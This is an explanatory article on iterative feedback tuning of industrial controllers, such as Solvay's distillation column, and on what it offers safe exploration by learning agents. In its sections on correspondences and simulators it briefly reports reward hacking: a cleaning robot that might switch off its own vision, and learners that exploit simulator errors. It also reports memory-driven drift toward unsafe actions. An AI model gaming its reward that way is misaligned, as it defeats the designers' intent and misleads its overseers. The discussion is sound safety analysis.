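# Tuning a controller on a running plant as a model for safe exploration by learning agents

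## Learning on a system that has to keep running

Iterative feedback tuning (IFT) is a method in control engineering for improving a controller while the machine or industrial process it controls keeps running. Engineers run experiments with the existing controller, use the recordings to estimate which way to change its settings, change them by a small step, and repeat. In artificial intelligence, safe exploration is the problem of keeping the harm done during learning within a set limit when an agent has to try things whose results are uncertain. Both involve learning by trial on a system that people depend on. How much of the engineers' procedure an AI developer can borrow depends a good deal on details, so it helps to start with one actual plant.

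### The distillation column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Vapor rises through a stack of trays while liquid runs down, and the operators need to keep the temperature on a given tray near a chosen value, the setpoint. In the 1990s the chemical company Solvay had a column where the tray temperature wandered too much, as Hjalmarsson, Gevers and colleagues (1998) describe. A controller was already running, and the column worked, but not very well. For critical loops like this one, Solvay did not allow anyone to disconnect the controller or push the process into a sustained oscillation, which are two common ways of getting data for tuning. The engineers also had no model to calculate with, because nobody knew how long the temperature took to start responding to a change or how fast it then moved.

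The column is the *plant*, the physical system under control. The *controller* is the rule that turns measurements into inputs to the plant, such as more or less heating. Solvay used a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which computes the input from the present error, the error accumulated over time, and the rate of change. Adjustable parameters set how much each of these counts. The connected plant and controller form the *closed loop*, in which the temperature affects the heating, which in turn affects the temperature. "Opening the loop" means breaking that connection.

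To tune anything, the engineers need a number that tells them whether one setting beats another. This is the *criterion*. In IFT it usually has the form

$$J(\rho) = \frac{1}{2N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(y_t(\rho)-y_t^{d}\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{N}u_t(\rho)^2\right]$$

where ρ stands for the controller's parameters, y for the measured output, y^d for the desired output, u for the input and N for the number of measurements. The weight λ sets how heavily control effort counts against the controller, and the symbol E means an average over the random disturbances that hit the plant. At Solvay λ was zero. Each experiment lasted five hours with a measurement every 15 seconds, so N was 1,200 and the criterion was simply half the average squared temperature deviation.

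Six rounds of IFT cut the control error by 70%. The original controller had reacted too weakly and made too little use of the rate of change. The criterion, measured at the start of each round, was 0.80, 1.00, 0.57, 0.37, 0.22 and 0.14. It rose to 1.00 when an abnormal disturbance hit the column. The criterion is an average over disturbances, so even a single five-hour run gives only a noisy estimate of it.

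A closed loop is *stable* if bounded disturbances produce only bounded signals in it. Stability depends on the whole loop, so examining the controller alone is not enough to establish it. A good criterion value does not guarantee it either. Hjalmarsson and colleagues warn that a controller that destabilizes the plant can score close to the optimum if the signals during the experiments are not varied enough. They saw a milder failure when they applied IFT to an electric motor with backlash, or play, in its pulleys. Their initial controller did well on the motor without backlash, but with backlash it made the motor swing back and forth indefinitely, which would be unacceptable on a running plant even though the swings stayed bounded.

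In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, the rule for choosing actions is called the *policy*. Solvay's PID controller is a policy with very few parameters. The *baseline* is the controller or policy already known to work. The column's baseline was its old PID settings, which were mediocre, but the engineers understood them and could put them back.

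### Two things called exploration

An engineer who replaces the old PID settings with new ones is trying a new policy. An agent can also explore while its policy stays as it is, by now and then doing something the policy would not have chosen. The literature uses the word "exploration" for both. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025) separates them as action-based and parameter-based exploration, and *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives each a one-line formula:

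- new actions: $a_t = \mu(s_t;\theta) + \epsilon_t$, with fresh random noise $\epsilon_t$ at every time step;
- new policy: $a_t = \mu(s_t;\theta + \epsilon)$, with one random change $\epsilon$ drawn at the start of a trial and kept until it ends.

Here s is the state of the system, a the action, μ the policy and θ its parameters. On the column, exploring with new actions would mean adding a random adjustment to the heating the controller computes every 15 seconds. Exploring with a new policy would mean changing one PID setting and keeping the new value for five hours.

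*A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics* (Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters, 2013) mostly treats trying a new policy in each trial as safer than adding noise at every step, at least for real robots. Noise at every step makes the motor commands jump, which can damage the machine. It is also a poor way to learn, because the robot's dynamics smooth out the small jolts before anyone can measure their effect. A policy held fixed through a whole trial can produce the same behavior again, so the trial tests something the engineers could keep.

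*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warns instead that exploring with one coherent policy over a long stretch could do more harm than random actions, because a bad policy is bad consistently. Both warnings seem right, and they concern different failures. The effects of random nudges would largely cancel out in a slow plant like the column, but a controller whose long-run gain has the wrong sign responds to every error by making it bigger. Hjalmarsson and colleagues describe how tuning can produce this fault when it nearly cancels the part of the controller that accumulates past error. So new policies may be gentler on the hardware from moment to moment, but somebody has to check each one before its trial and watch it during the trial.

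IFT explores by trying new policies, but with tighter restraint than the formula suggests. It moves the controller settings in the direction that closed-loop experiments indicate will lower the criterion, rather than drawing them at random, and the *step size* limits how far they move. The estimated direction may still be wrong, or the step too long. Most of the experiments only record normal operation, but one in each round also disturbs the plant a little, because the engineers add a test signal to the setpoint, built from the errors they have just recorded. The signal's effect is normally small compared with ordinary disturbances, except in flexible mechanical structures, where it has sometimes caused excessive vibration. Engineers can scale the signal down, but this makes the estimate noisier.

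A PID controller has a handful of parameters, vastly fewer than the neural networks behind present-day agents. This matters because exploring in parameter space gets harder as the number of parameters grows, as *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* notes. In 2013, Deisenroth and colleagues put the practical range for learning directly on a robot at up to a few hundred parameters.

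### Where the two ideas came from

IFT grew out of doubts about the older, natural idea of alternating between modelling a plant and redesigning its controller. Gevers (2001) points out in *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design* that most industrial plants already run under feedback, and the usual job is to replace the present controller with a better one. Around 1990, engineers began doing this by fitting a simple model to data from the running loop, designing a controller for the model, installing it, and repeating the process with new data.

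The recorded data depend on the controller, and the controller depends on the model, so changing the model changes the data it has to fit. Because standard fitting methods cannot handle this, the schemes kept the old controller fixed during each fit, in the hope that alternating between fitting and redesign would settle somewhere good. Åström and Nilsson, in *Analysis of a Scheme for Iterated Identification and Control* (1994), asked whether the alternation had resting points and whether those were stable. Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers (1995), in *Optimality and sub-optimality of iterative identification and control design schemes*, showed that with a simplified model it need not reach even a local minimum of the design objective. But Gevers reports that in practice the first few rounds brought most of the improvement, and that things typically went wrong only for people who kept iterating.

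*A convergent iterative restricted complexity control design scheme* (1994) dropped the model and adjusted the controller's parameters directly, using closed-loop measurements. It appeared a year before the analysis that had prompted it, which was by the same three authors. The idea had a precursor in adaptive control, in work by Narendra and coworkers some thirty years earlier. The new scheme added the result that the parameters converge to a point where small changes no longer improve the criterion. As Gevers states plainly, this result requires every controller along the way to keep the loop stable. IFT does not guarantee that stability, so engineers have to ensure it with separate checks.

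*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* put safe exploration on the AI safety agenda as one of five practical research problems about accidents. Its running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, takes its wording of the problem from a 2014 paper by Pecka and Svoboda: the agent should respect safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. A plant engineer would recognize this requirement. *Concrete Problems* also suggests that developers could build a baseline policy from human demonstrations and then limit how far exploration departs from it, which resembles the column example.

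Reinforcement learning could put off the question of safe exploration for a long time because it developed on simulators. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) traces the split between reinforcement learning and control to the systems each field worked on. Simulators allow millions of interactions, often with no stability or safety constraints. Control engineers worked on physical plants, where stability and safety came first and optimality was often a luxury.

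Many situations are too complex for a simulator to capture perfectly, so Amodei and colleagues expect that agents that act in the world will probably always need some real-world exploration. Learning algorithms can also exploit a simulator's mistakes. Deisenroth and colleagues mention learned models of robots that contained negative masses or negative friction, which the learning algorithm used to get a good score with a poor policy. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) adds that agents trained where errors have no consequences can learn aggressive trial and error and carry it over to places where errors are irreversible.

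### What corresponds to what

The vocabularies of control and reinforcement learning match closely, and people in both fields have known this for decades. Sutton, Barto and Williams made the connection in the title of their 1992 paper, *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*. Bertsekas's survey *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a short glossary in which the agent is the controller, the environment is the system, and reward is the opposite of cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020), a primer, gives "a plant or process" as its example of an environment. The table below extends the pairing to deployed agents.

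| Tuning on a plant | Learning agent | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Environment | Yes |
| Controller | Policy | Yes |
| Criterion, to be lowered | Reward, to be raised | Yes, with the sign reversed |
| Experiment | Deployment period | Yes, while the policy stays fixed |
| Range of possible inputs | Set of possible actions | **Doubtful** |
| Desired output | Goal | **Doubtful** |

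The condition in the fourth row is easy to break. The controller's settings stay fixed during an IFT experiment, but some deployed agents store their experience and use it in later decisions, so their behavior changes during the trial meant to test it. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that records of harmful tasks in an agent's memory gradually biased it toward unsafe actions. Developers can meet the condition by freezing the agent's memory during each trial.

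They have no such easy remedy for the set of possible actions. In the standard theory, the designer specifies that set. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a can-collecting robot that may search, wait or, when its battery is low, recharge. The designers leave recharging off the list when the battery is full because it would be foolish. Whatever settings IFT arrives at, the column's controller can likewise only send a number within the actuator's range. An agent that writes and runs its own programs has no fixed list of actions, and nobody can review all its options beforehand.

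Putting a minus sign in front of a control criterion turns it into a reward. Solvay's engineers chose the desired temperature, and a PID controller has no way of tampering with the thermometer. The textbook chapter similarly assumes that an agent cannot change at will how its reward is computed, because the computation happens outside the agent. That assumption can fail, as with Amodei and colleagues' example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess in an office and might switch off its own vision. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the measured objective in a way the designers did not intend.

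Sutton and colleagues' paper makes a distinction that widens the gap. In regulation and tracking, which is the column's case, the objective is to follow a reference. In optimal control, the objective is to maximize or minimize some quantity, and no reference trajectory is required. A setpoint specifies good behavior at every moment of the five hours, whereas a reward for a finished task leaves the method unspecified, so an agent can score highly through behavior that nobody had in mind.

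## Measuring which way to adjust the controller

Solvay's engineers had a setpoint and a criterion, so they could tell a good five hours of operation from a bad one, but they still had to find out which way to move the PID settings. The obvious method is to run the column with one setting nudged up, run it again with that setting nudged down, and compare the scores. With three settings, that takes six runs per round, each under an untried controller. IFT finds the slope of the criterion with respect to every setting at once, keeps the present controller in place throughout, and needs no model of the column.

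### Why the slope depends on the plant

The *gradient* of the criterion is a list of slopes, one per setting. Each slope gives the change in the criterion J per unit change in that setting. Differentiating J gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\rho} = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(y_t-y_t^{d}\big)\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial\rho} + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{N}u_t\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial\rho}\right]$$

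The recording contains the deviations y − y^d and the inputs u, but not the two derivatives. These describe how the entire temperature and heating curves would have differed if the setting had been slightly different that day.

Take the simplest arrangement, in which the controller sees only the error between the reference r (the setpoint, possibly varying over time) and the measurement y. Engineers call this a controller with one degree of freedom. Write G for the plant, C for the controller and v for the disturbances:

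$$y = Gu + v, \qquad u = C(r-y)$$

G and C stand for operations on whole signals, and both are linear: doubling the signal that goes in doubles the signal that comes out. A small change in a setting affects the input in two ways. The controller reacts differently to the same error, and the error itself changes because the output has changed. With a prime for the derivative with respect to the setting,

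$$y' = Gu', \qquad u' = C'(r-y) - Cy'$$

The disturbance has dropped out, since it does not depend on the controller. Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for y′ gives

$$y' = \frac{C'}{C}\,T\,(r-y), \qquad T = \frac{GC}{1+GC}$$

The engineers wrote the controller, so they know C and C′, and they have recorded r − y. The only unknown is T, which contains the plant. Hjalmarsson and colleagues point out that an older method, model reference adaptive control, replaced T with the designers' desired response. This approximation is poor while the loop's actual response is still far from the desired one.

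### Using the loop as the calculator

T has a physical meaning. It is what the closed loop does to its reference: put a signal in as the setpoint, and T applied to that signal comes out as the measurement, plus the usual disturbances. Nobody needs to know T in order to apply it. The engineers can feed the recorded error r − y back in as the reference and record the result. One round for a controller with one degree of freedom therefore has two experiments:

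1. Run the plant normally with reference r. Record the output y₁ and the input u₁.
2. Keep the same controller and run the plant with reference r − y₁. Record y₂ and u₂.

The missing derivatives are then approximately (C′/C)y₂ for the output and (C′/C)u₂ for the input. A computer does this last filtering after the run. Only C′ differs from one setting to the next, so the same two recordings give the slopes for any number of settings.

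Disturbances in the normal run do not harm the estimate, because the formula estimates how the output would have changed on that particular day, disturbances included. Disturbances in the test run do add noise, but they are independent of the first recording and their effect averages out to zero. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that it is not wrong in any consistent direction. *Learning to Tune with Biased Gradients* (Martínez-Jiménez, Miller-Murphy and colleagues, 2026) checked the recipe on linear simulations of car throttle valves by comparing its gradient with the one found directly by nudging each setting. The two gradients pointed in practically the same direction at all 177 stable combinations tested.

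When the setpoint is constant, as on the column, measuring everything as a deviation from it makes r zero, so the second reference is −y₁. The plant's own past disturbances then serve as the test signal, whereas most methods that fit a model need someone to disturb the plant deliberately.

### A plant with one setting

A small artificial plant makes the arithmetic visible:

$$y(t+1) = 0.9\,y(t) + 0.5\,u(t) + w(t), \qquad u(t) = -k\,y(t)$$

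The random noise w has variance 1. Without control, nine tenths of any deviation would survive to the next step. With control, the surviving fraction is 0.9 − 0.5k, and the loop is stable as long as this lies between −1 and 1, which means k between −0.2 and 3.8. Let the criterion be half of the variance of y plus 0.1 times the variance of u. Someone who knows the numbers 0.9 and 0.5 can write it down exactly:

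$$J(k) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1+0.1k^2}{1-(0.9-0.5k)^2}$$

At k = 0.4 the criterion is about 1.00 and its slope is about −1.29, so k should go up. The criterion's minimum is about 0.62, near k = 1.36.

Now suppose the engineer does not know 0.9 and 0.5. The normal run at k = 0.4 produces y₁ and u₁. For the test run the reference is −y₁, so the controller applies u₂ = −0.4(y₁ + y₂). Here C is just k, so C′ is 1 and C′/C is 1/0.4, or 2.5. The estimated slope is

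$$\hat g = \frac{2.5}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(y_1(t)\,y_2(t) + 0.1\,u_1(t)\,u_2(t)\big)$$

Over a long run, the product y₁y₂ averages −0.538 and u₁u₂ averages 0.228. The estimated slope is then 2.5 × (−0.538 + 0.023) = −1.29, which is correct. The calculation doesn't use the plant's coefficients. The negative average of y₁y₂ means that stronger control would have pulled the output down when it was high and up when it was low. The small positive term accounts for the extra control effort.

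Because real runs are finite, the estimate has random error. With 1,000 measurements per run, its standard error is about 0.33, so it almost always has the right sign. With 100, the standard error is about 1.0, and roughly one estimate in ten would lead the engineer to adjust the controller in the wrong direction.

### Why some controllers need a third run

Many controllers treat the reference and the measurement differently, computing u = C_r r − C_y y. They have two degrees of freedom. Solvay's PID controller was one of them, because its rate-of-change term acted on the measured temperature alone and not on the error. The same algebra now gives two terms:

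$$y' = \frac{1}{C_r}\Big[(C_r'-C_y')\,T\,r + C_y'\,T\,(r-y)\Big]$$

The test run supplies T(r − y), as before. The new quantity is Tr, the loop's response to its ordinary reference. Reusing the recording from the normal run would save an experiment, but that recording contains some disturbances as well as this response.

Reusing the data from the normal run to compute the derivative could bias the gradient estimate. To form the gradient, the engineers multiply the derivative by the deviation y₁ − y^d, which contains the disturbances of the normal run. If the derivative contained the same disturbances, the product would include a disturbance multiplied by a filtered copy of itself, which need not average to zero however long the run lasts. Repeating the normal run gives new disturbances, unrelated to the earlier ones, so the error averages out.

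| Run | Reference | What the recording supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | r | Deviations and inputs, y₁ and u₁ |
| Test | r − y₁ | Response to the recorded error, y₂ and u₂ |
| Repeat of normal | r | Response to the ordinary reference, with fresh disturbances, y₃ and u₃ |

The repeat takes only time, since the plant runs as usual while the engineers record data. When r is zero, Tr is also zero, and the engineers can skip the repeat.

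### From the slope to a new setting

Each round ends with an update:

$$\rho_{i+1} = \rho_i - \gamma_i R_i^{-1}\hat g_i$$

Here γ is the step size and R is a matrix that rescales the gradient. If R is the identity matrix, the settings move straight down the estimated slope. This works badly when one setting matters far more than another. IFT normally uses the *Gauss-Newton* matrix, which needs no further experiments:

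$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\widehat{\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial\rho}}\,\widehat{\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial\rho}}^{\!\top} + \lambda\,\widehat{\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial\rho}}\,\widehat{\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial\rho}}^{\!\top}\right]$$

R approximates the curvature of the criterion. Where the output is very sensitive to a setting, R is large and the setting changes little. Hjalmarsson and colleagues found that using R worked better in practice than following the plain gradient.

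Noise biases the matrix R but not the gradient, because the matrix squares the estimated derivatives and squared noise does not average to zero. Without noise in the test run, R for the artificial plant at k = 0.4 would be 2.9, and a full step (γ = 1) would take k to 0.84. A second step would take it to about 1.25, close to the minimum. With the noise included, R is 15.4 and the full step reaches only 0.48. Six rounds of following the average gradient bring k to about 1.04 and the criterion to 0.65. Longer runs do not reduce this bias, because the average of the squared noise does not depend on the length of the run. The bias at least makes the steps too small rather than too large.

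*Improving Convergence of Iterative Feedback Tuning* (Huusom, Poulsen and Jørgensen, 2009) simulated a severe case of weak signals, in which the controller had only disturbances to work against. Ten rounds of standard IFT hardly improved the criterion, although its best reachable value was about a third of the starting value. Adding a designed disturbance to the control input in the first run of each round lowered the criterion by 24% after ten rounds. Also using a rough model of the plant to choose the step length gave a 37% reduction. The drawback is that the engineers are then tuning for a plant with the added disturbance, which is not quite the plant they run.

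The controller on Solvay's column also had only disturbances to reject, yet it improved a great deal in six rounds. The difference is probably due to the starting controller, since Huusom and colleagues deliberately began with a very poorly tuned one. The test signal reaches the plant through the controller, so a very weak controller hardly passes it on. IFT seems best suited to improving a loop that already works tolerably.

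The convergence theorem requires the step sizes to shrink over time, for instance as 1/i in round i, and assumes that every controller along the way keeps the loop stable. Huusom and colleagues consider such a shrinking schedule too slow for most industrial purposes, and practitioners often keep γ at 1 for a handful of rounds and then stop.

### What happened on real equipment

Solvay used IFT on furnace temperatures, distillation columns and the flow through an evaporator, all of which already had PID controllers. Two to six rounds were typically enough. Variance fell by 25% for the evaporator flow and by up to 87% for the temperature on a distillation tray. An 87% cut in variance is a 64% cut in standard deviation, which is close to the 70% fall in control error after six rounds on the column described earlier, if "control error" refers to the typical deviation.

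Six rounds of two five-hour experiments take 60 hours, or 90 if each round also repeats the normal run. That is slow by laboratory standards, but the column was making product the whole time. The evaporator needed much less time. Its reference was a three-minute ramp followed by twelve minutes at a constant value, so three rounds of three runs take a little over two hours. Over five days of operation afterwards, the spread of the flow error was more than 25% smaller.

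The column data also allow a check on the gradients themselves. From each round's measurements the engineers predicted the criterion for the next controller:

| Round | Predicted from the round before | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The prediction for round 2, 0.36, was far off because of that round's abnormal disturbance. The other predictions were within about 0.04 of the actual results. A gradient that was mostly noise would be very unlikely to give such accurate predictions, so the improvement was probably not luck.

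The electric motor with backlash was a harder test because backlash violates the assumption of linearity. Its controller had four settings, one more than a PID controller. Each experiment lasted 30 seconds, with 25 measurements per second, and the engineers took six full Gauss-Newton steps. The initial loop oscillated endlessly, and Hjalmarsson and colleagues call the improvement striking. The final coefficients imply that the controller's response to accumulated error became about two thirds weaker. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one motor with one disturbance pattern, and the theory does not guarantee it.

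In a recent case, *Learning to Tune with Biased Gradients*, Martínez-Jiménez and colleagues tuned a two-setting controller on throttle valves, which are cheap and have strong friction. Each round used two ten-second experiments, so the 20 rounds took less than seven minutes of measurement. On one valve, the typical tracking error in a separate validation test fell from 7.25° to 6.71°, about 7%, and three separate tuning runs ended at nearly the same controller. The gain was far smaller than Solvay's. The starting controller was already decent, and friction biases the gradient on this kind of hardware. The criterion did not penalize overshoot separately, and the valve's overshoot on upward steps rose from 8% to 36% after tuning.

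### What the test run costs the plant

During the test run, the engineers feed old disturbances back into the process on top of the new ones. On a plant that operates continuously, with two runs per round of tuning, these test runs take up half of the tuning time.

For a controller with one degree of freedom the added movement is usually modest. The old disturbances have already passed through the loop once, which weakened the slow ones, and now they pass through it again as a reference, which weakens the fast ones. On the artificial plant the test signal raises the variance of the output by 23% for the duration of the run. Engineers can scale the signal before injecting it, then divide the recorded response by the same factor:

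| Test signal | Extra output variance in the test run | Standard error of the slope, 1,000 measurements per run |
|---|---|---|
| Half size | 6% | 0.57 |
| Full size | 23% | 0.33 |
| Double size | 92% | 0.23 |

Doubling the signal also lengthens the first Gauss-Newton step from 0.08 to 0.21, because the squared noise matters less. But the standard error stays above 0.19 however large the signal is, because the normal run is only a sample of the disturbances.

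van Solingen, Mulders and van Wingerden (2017), in *Iterative feedback tuning of wind turbine controllers*, found the same trade-off in a detailed simulation of a 5-megawatt turbine. They tuned the controller that damps oscillations in the drivetrain, with three 20-second experiments and a short pause per round, 70 seconds in all. From a poor starting point it took about ten rounds to catch up with controllers that had started from a good design. A larger test signal made the settings converge faster, but it also moved the generator torque more, and the torque is what loads the machinery.

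The main exception is that the test signal has caused excessive vibration in flexible structures. A structure with little damping rings at a particular frequency, and if the recorded error contains that frequency, the test run can drive the structure with its own vibration. Hjalmarsson and colleagues say this happens mostly in the first few rounds, when the controller has not yet improved enough to offset the added noise. They suggest shrinking the signal. They also suggest calculating the gradient from a fitted model of the closed loop for the first few rounds, then switching to real test runs once the loop is better behaved. Using a model temporarily gives up some of the appeal of a method that doesn't need one.

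### Compared with random perturbation

The engineers at Solvay faced a problem that also arises in reinforcement learning. A *policy gradient* method estimates how the expected reward changes with the policy's parameters, usually by varying the parameters or the actions at random. It does not need a model of the environment.

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, set out simple versions of both. To perturb the parameters, the learner draws a random direction z of length one, runs the policy with its d parameters shifted a distance δ along z, runs it again with the opposite shift, and estimates

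$$\hat g = \frac{d\,\big(J(\theta+\delta z)-J(\theta-\delta z)\big)}{2\delta}\,z$$

To perturb the actions, the learner follows the policy until a randomly chosen moment, makes one random change to the action, then returns to the policy and measures the resulting total. It uses the policy's known formula to work out which parameter changes would have altered the action in a similar way.

On the artificial plant with its single setting, shifting the parameter does almost as well as IFT. Runs of 1,000 measurements at k = 0.3 and k = 0.5 give a slope of −1.33 with a standard error of 0.58. Using k = 0.2 and k = 0.6 gives −1.46 with a standard error of 0.36, which is less noisy but further from the true −1.29. IFT gives −1.29 with a standard error of 0.33 from the same amount of data. The methods differ more in their effect on the plant. At k = 0.2 the output variance is 42% higher than at k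 = 0.4 for the whole run, and the plant is operating under a controller that nobody has tested. If the plant is already close to instability, such a shift could make it unstable. IFT leaves the controller unchanged while measuring, so this risk arises only when the next controller is installed.

The larger difference appears as the parameters multiply. Vemula and colleagues prove upper bounds on the number of samples needed to bring the squared length of the gradient below a tolerance ε:

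- perturbing parameters: on the order of d²/ε³, where d is the number of parameters;
- perturbing actions: on the order of p²H⁴/ε⁴, where p is the number of action variables and H the number of time steps in a trial.

Going from three parameters to 300 multiplies the first bound by 10,000, and doubling the length of a trial multiplies the second by 16. Neither change affects the other bound. These are worst-case guarantees rather than forecasts, but the experiments followed the same pattern. Perturbing actions worked better for recognizing handwritten digits, a one-step task with a network of 21,840 parameters. On simulated swimming and running robots with small linear policies, perturbing parameters worked better once the trials were long enough. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) illustrates why with an example that has six action variables. Perturbing the actions there means searching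 6,000 dimensions, compared with 17 for the parameters by the paper's count.

For a single loop, IFT avoids both bounds. An extra setting needs no extra run, although more slopes must then be estimated from the same data. With several inputs and outputs, the standard method needs a separate test run for each pairing of an input with an output. *Randomized iterative feedback tuning for fast MIMO feedback design* (Aarnoudse, den Toom and Oomen, 2025) reduces this to one run by randomizing the test signal, while leaving the controller unchanged. The method gives the recorded errors random plus and minus signs, injects them all together, and then uses the known signs to separate their effects, so that the cross-effects cancel on average. In a trial on two motor-driven masses joined by an elastic band, with 16 controller settings, the standard method needed four test runs per round and the randomized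 method needed one, and both took about the same number of rounds.

For comparison, *Policy Gradient Methods for Discrete Time Linear Quadratic Regulator With Random Parameters* (2023) simulated a system with three state variables, two inputs and six controller gains. Its model-free version used 500 trials of 30 steps for every update. At the column's rate of one measurement every 15 seconds, one update would take more than 62 hours. Every trial also began from a fresh random state, and a running plant cannot be reset 500 times. The simulation was not trying to minimize the number of trials, so its trial count is better evidence of ordinary practice than of what is possible.

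The theory has become much less demanding since then. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) proved that testing randomly shifted controllers is enough to find the best linear controller, in a number of trials that grows only polynomially. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (2025) reports that early analyses required about 1/ε⁴ samples, where ε is the remaining gap to the best controller, so halving the gap took 16 times the data. Its own method needs fewer samples because it reuses one set of data for all updates. *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Li and Xie, 2026) reduces the number to about 1/ε, with only a few interactions per update and a high probability that the loop stays stable throughout. This result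 covers linear plants with a quadratic cost, a setting close to that of IFT.

Doing without a model is a disadvantage for all these methods. When *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) compared several of them on a linear problem, a controller designed from a fitted model did substantially better. IFT makes most sense where a usable model is hard to get and the controller is simple, as at Solvay. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) still lists IFT among the standard tuning methods and notes that tuning a few parameters of a fixed controller often takes substantially less data than general deep reinforcement learning.

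IFT needs fewer runs than policy gradients because it relies on two conditions that they don't require. The loop has to be close to linear, so that its response to the recorded error shows what a small change of settings would do. It also needs a reference input where the engineers can inject that error. A robot learning to walk stops being close to linear whenever a foot hits the ground. A software agent told to finish a task usually has no such reference input, so its developers have to try variations and compare the results.

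## Checking the next controller before connecting it

The main risk in a round of IFT comes when the engineers install the new settings. If those settings make the loop unstable, the column's temperature may swing further with every correction. Engineers can avoid much of this risk because they can often work out in advance whether the new loop will be stable, using the new controller's formula and recordings of the plant under the old one.

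### What the convergence theorem assumes

The IFT convergence theorem of Hjalmarsson and colleagues applies to a closed, bounded and convex set D of controller settings. Convex means that the straight line between any two members stays inside D. Every controller in D must keep the loop stable by at least some fixed margin. The disturbances must be bounded, and independent from one experiment to the next. The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as they do when step i has size 1/i. If every controller in a run lies in D, the settings then converge to points where the gradient is zero.

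The theorem doesn't apply to a run if even one of its controllers falls outside D. On the artificial plant of the previous section, which is stable for gains k between −0.2 and 3.8, D could be the interval from 0 to 3.5. The update rule doesn't guarantee that k stays inside this interval, and on a real plant nobody knows where such an interval ends. Solvay also kept the step size at 1 in every round, which the theorem doesn't allow in an unlimited run. So Solvay's results are evidence that IFT works in practice, but the theorem doesn't really explain them.

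Averaging two safe controllers can produce an unsafe one. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* shows that, for some plants with three or more state variables, two controllers can each keep the loop stable while their average does not.

*Data-driven controller tuning with integrated stability constraint* (van Heusden, Karimi and Bonvin, 2008) points out that other ways of computing a controller directly from data have the same problem. Measurement noise or a badly chosen target response can produce a controller that destabilizes the plant. If the target is badly chosen, even the controller that would achieve it exactly may be destabilizing. Engineers therefore usually test each controller after computing it and before installing it.

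### Inspecting the controller and predicting its score

The easiest check is to compare Bode plots of the new and old controllers, which Hjalmarsson and colleagues suggest doing before installing the new one. A Bode plot shows how strongly a controller amplifies a sine wave of each frequency and how far it shifts the wave in time (the phase). If the plots look too different, the engineers can shorten the step or record for longer to get a better gradient.

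This comparison can catch when tuning has nearly cancelled the part of the controller that accumulates past error. The controller's formula then has a root close to 1, and the sign of the long-run gain depends on whether the root is slightly below or slightly above 1. The amplification curves of the two cases look almost the same, but their phases differ by 180 degrees at the lowest frequencies. Hjalmarsson and colleagues also recommend tracking these roots from round to round, so that the operator can notice the fault before it occurs.

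A second check predicts the next value of the criterion. Expanding the criterion to second order, with the estimated gradient ĝ and the Gauss-Newton matrix R, gives

$$J(\rho_{i+1}) \approx J(\rho_i) - \gamma\left(1-\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)\hat g^{\top}R^{-1}\hat g$$

On the artificial plant, with no noise in the test run, the predicted criterion after a full step from k = 0.4 is 0.71 and the actual value is 0.69. Solvay's engineers used this kind of expansion to make the predictions tabulated earlier, which were close except in the round with the abnormal disturbance. Similar expansions predict the output and input curves under the new controller, which helps in judging whether a step is too long.

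As a safety check, though, the prediction is weak. The formula predicts an improvement for any step size between 0 and 2, whatever the data. It does so even if noise has reversed the sign of the estimated gradient, because the prediction uses that same gradient. The formula also gives a finite number for every step, including steps that make the loop unstable. *Joint Modeling & Control Design*, a set of slides from a 2004 meeting in Vancouver, warns that engineers need to look at more than performance when they move between controllers, and plots a stability margin for the same range of step lengths.

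### The stability margin and the gap between controllers

For a sine wave of frequency ω, the plant G and the controller C each reduce to a complex number that gives amplification and phase. If 1 + GC is zero at some frequency, the loop can sustain an oscillation at that frequency on its own, which puts it at the edge of instability. The *stability margin* in the slides measures how far a stable loop is from this point:

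$$b(G,C)=\min_{\omega}\frac{|1+GC|}{\sqrt{1+|G|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|C|^2}}$$

It lies between 0 and 1. The distance between two controllers has a similar form, known as the Vinnicombe gap after the control theorist Glenn Vinnicombe:

$$\delta(C_1,C_2)=\max_{\omega}\frac{|C_1-C_2|}{\sqrt{1+|C_1|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|C_2|^2}}$$

If a pair of controllers fails an additional condition on phase, their gap counts as 1. Two positive constant gains always meet this condition.

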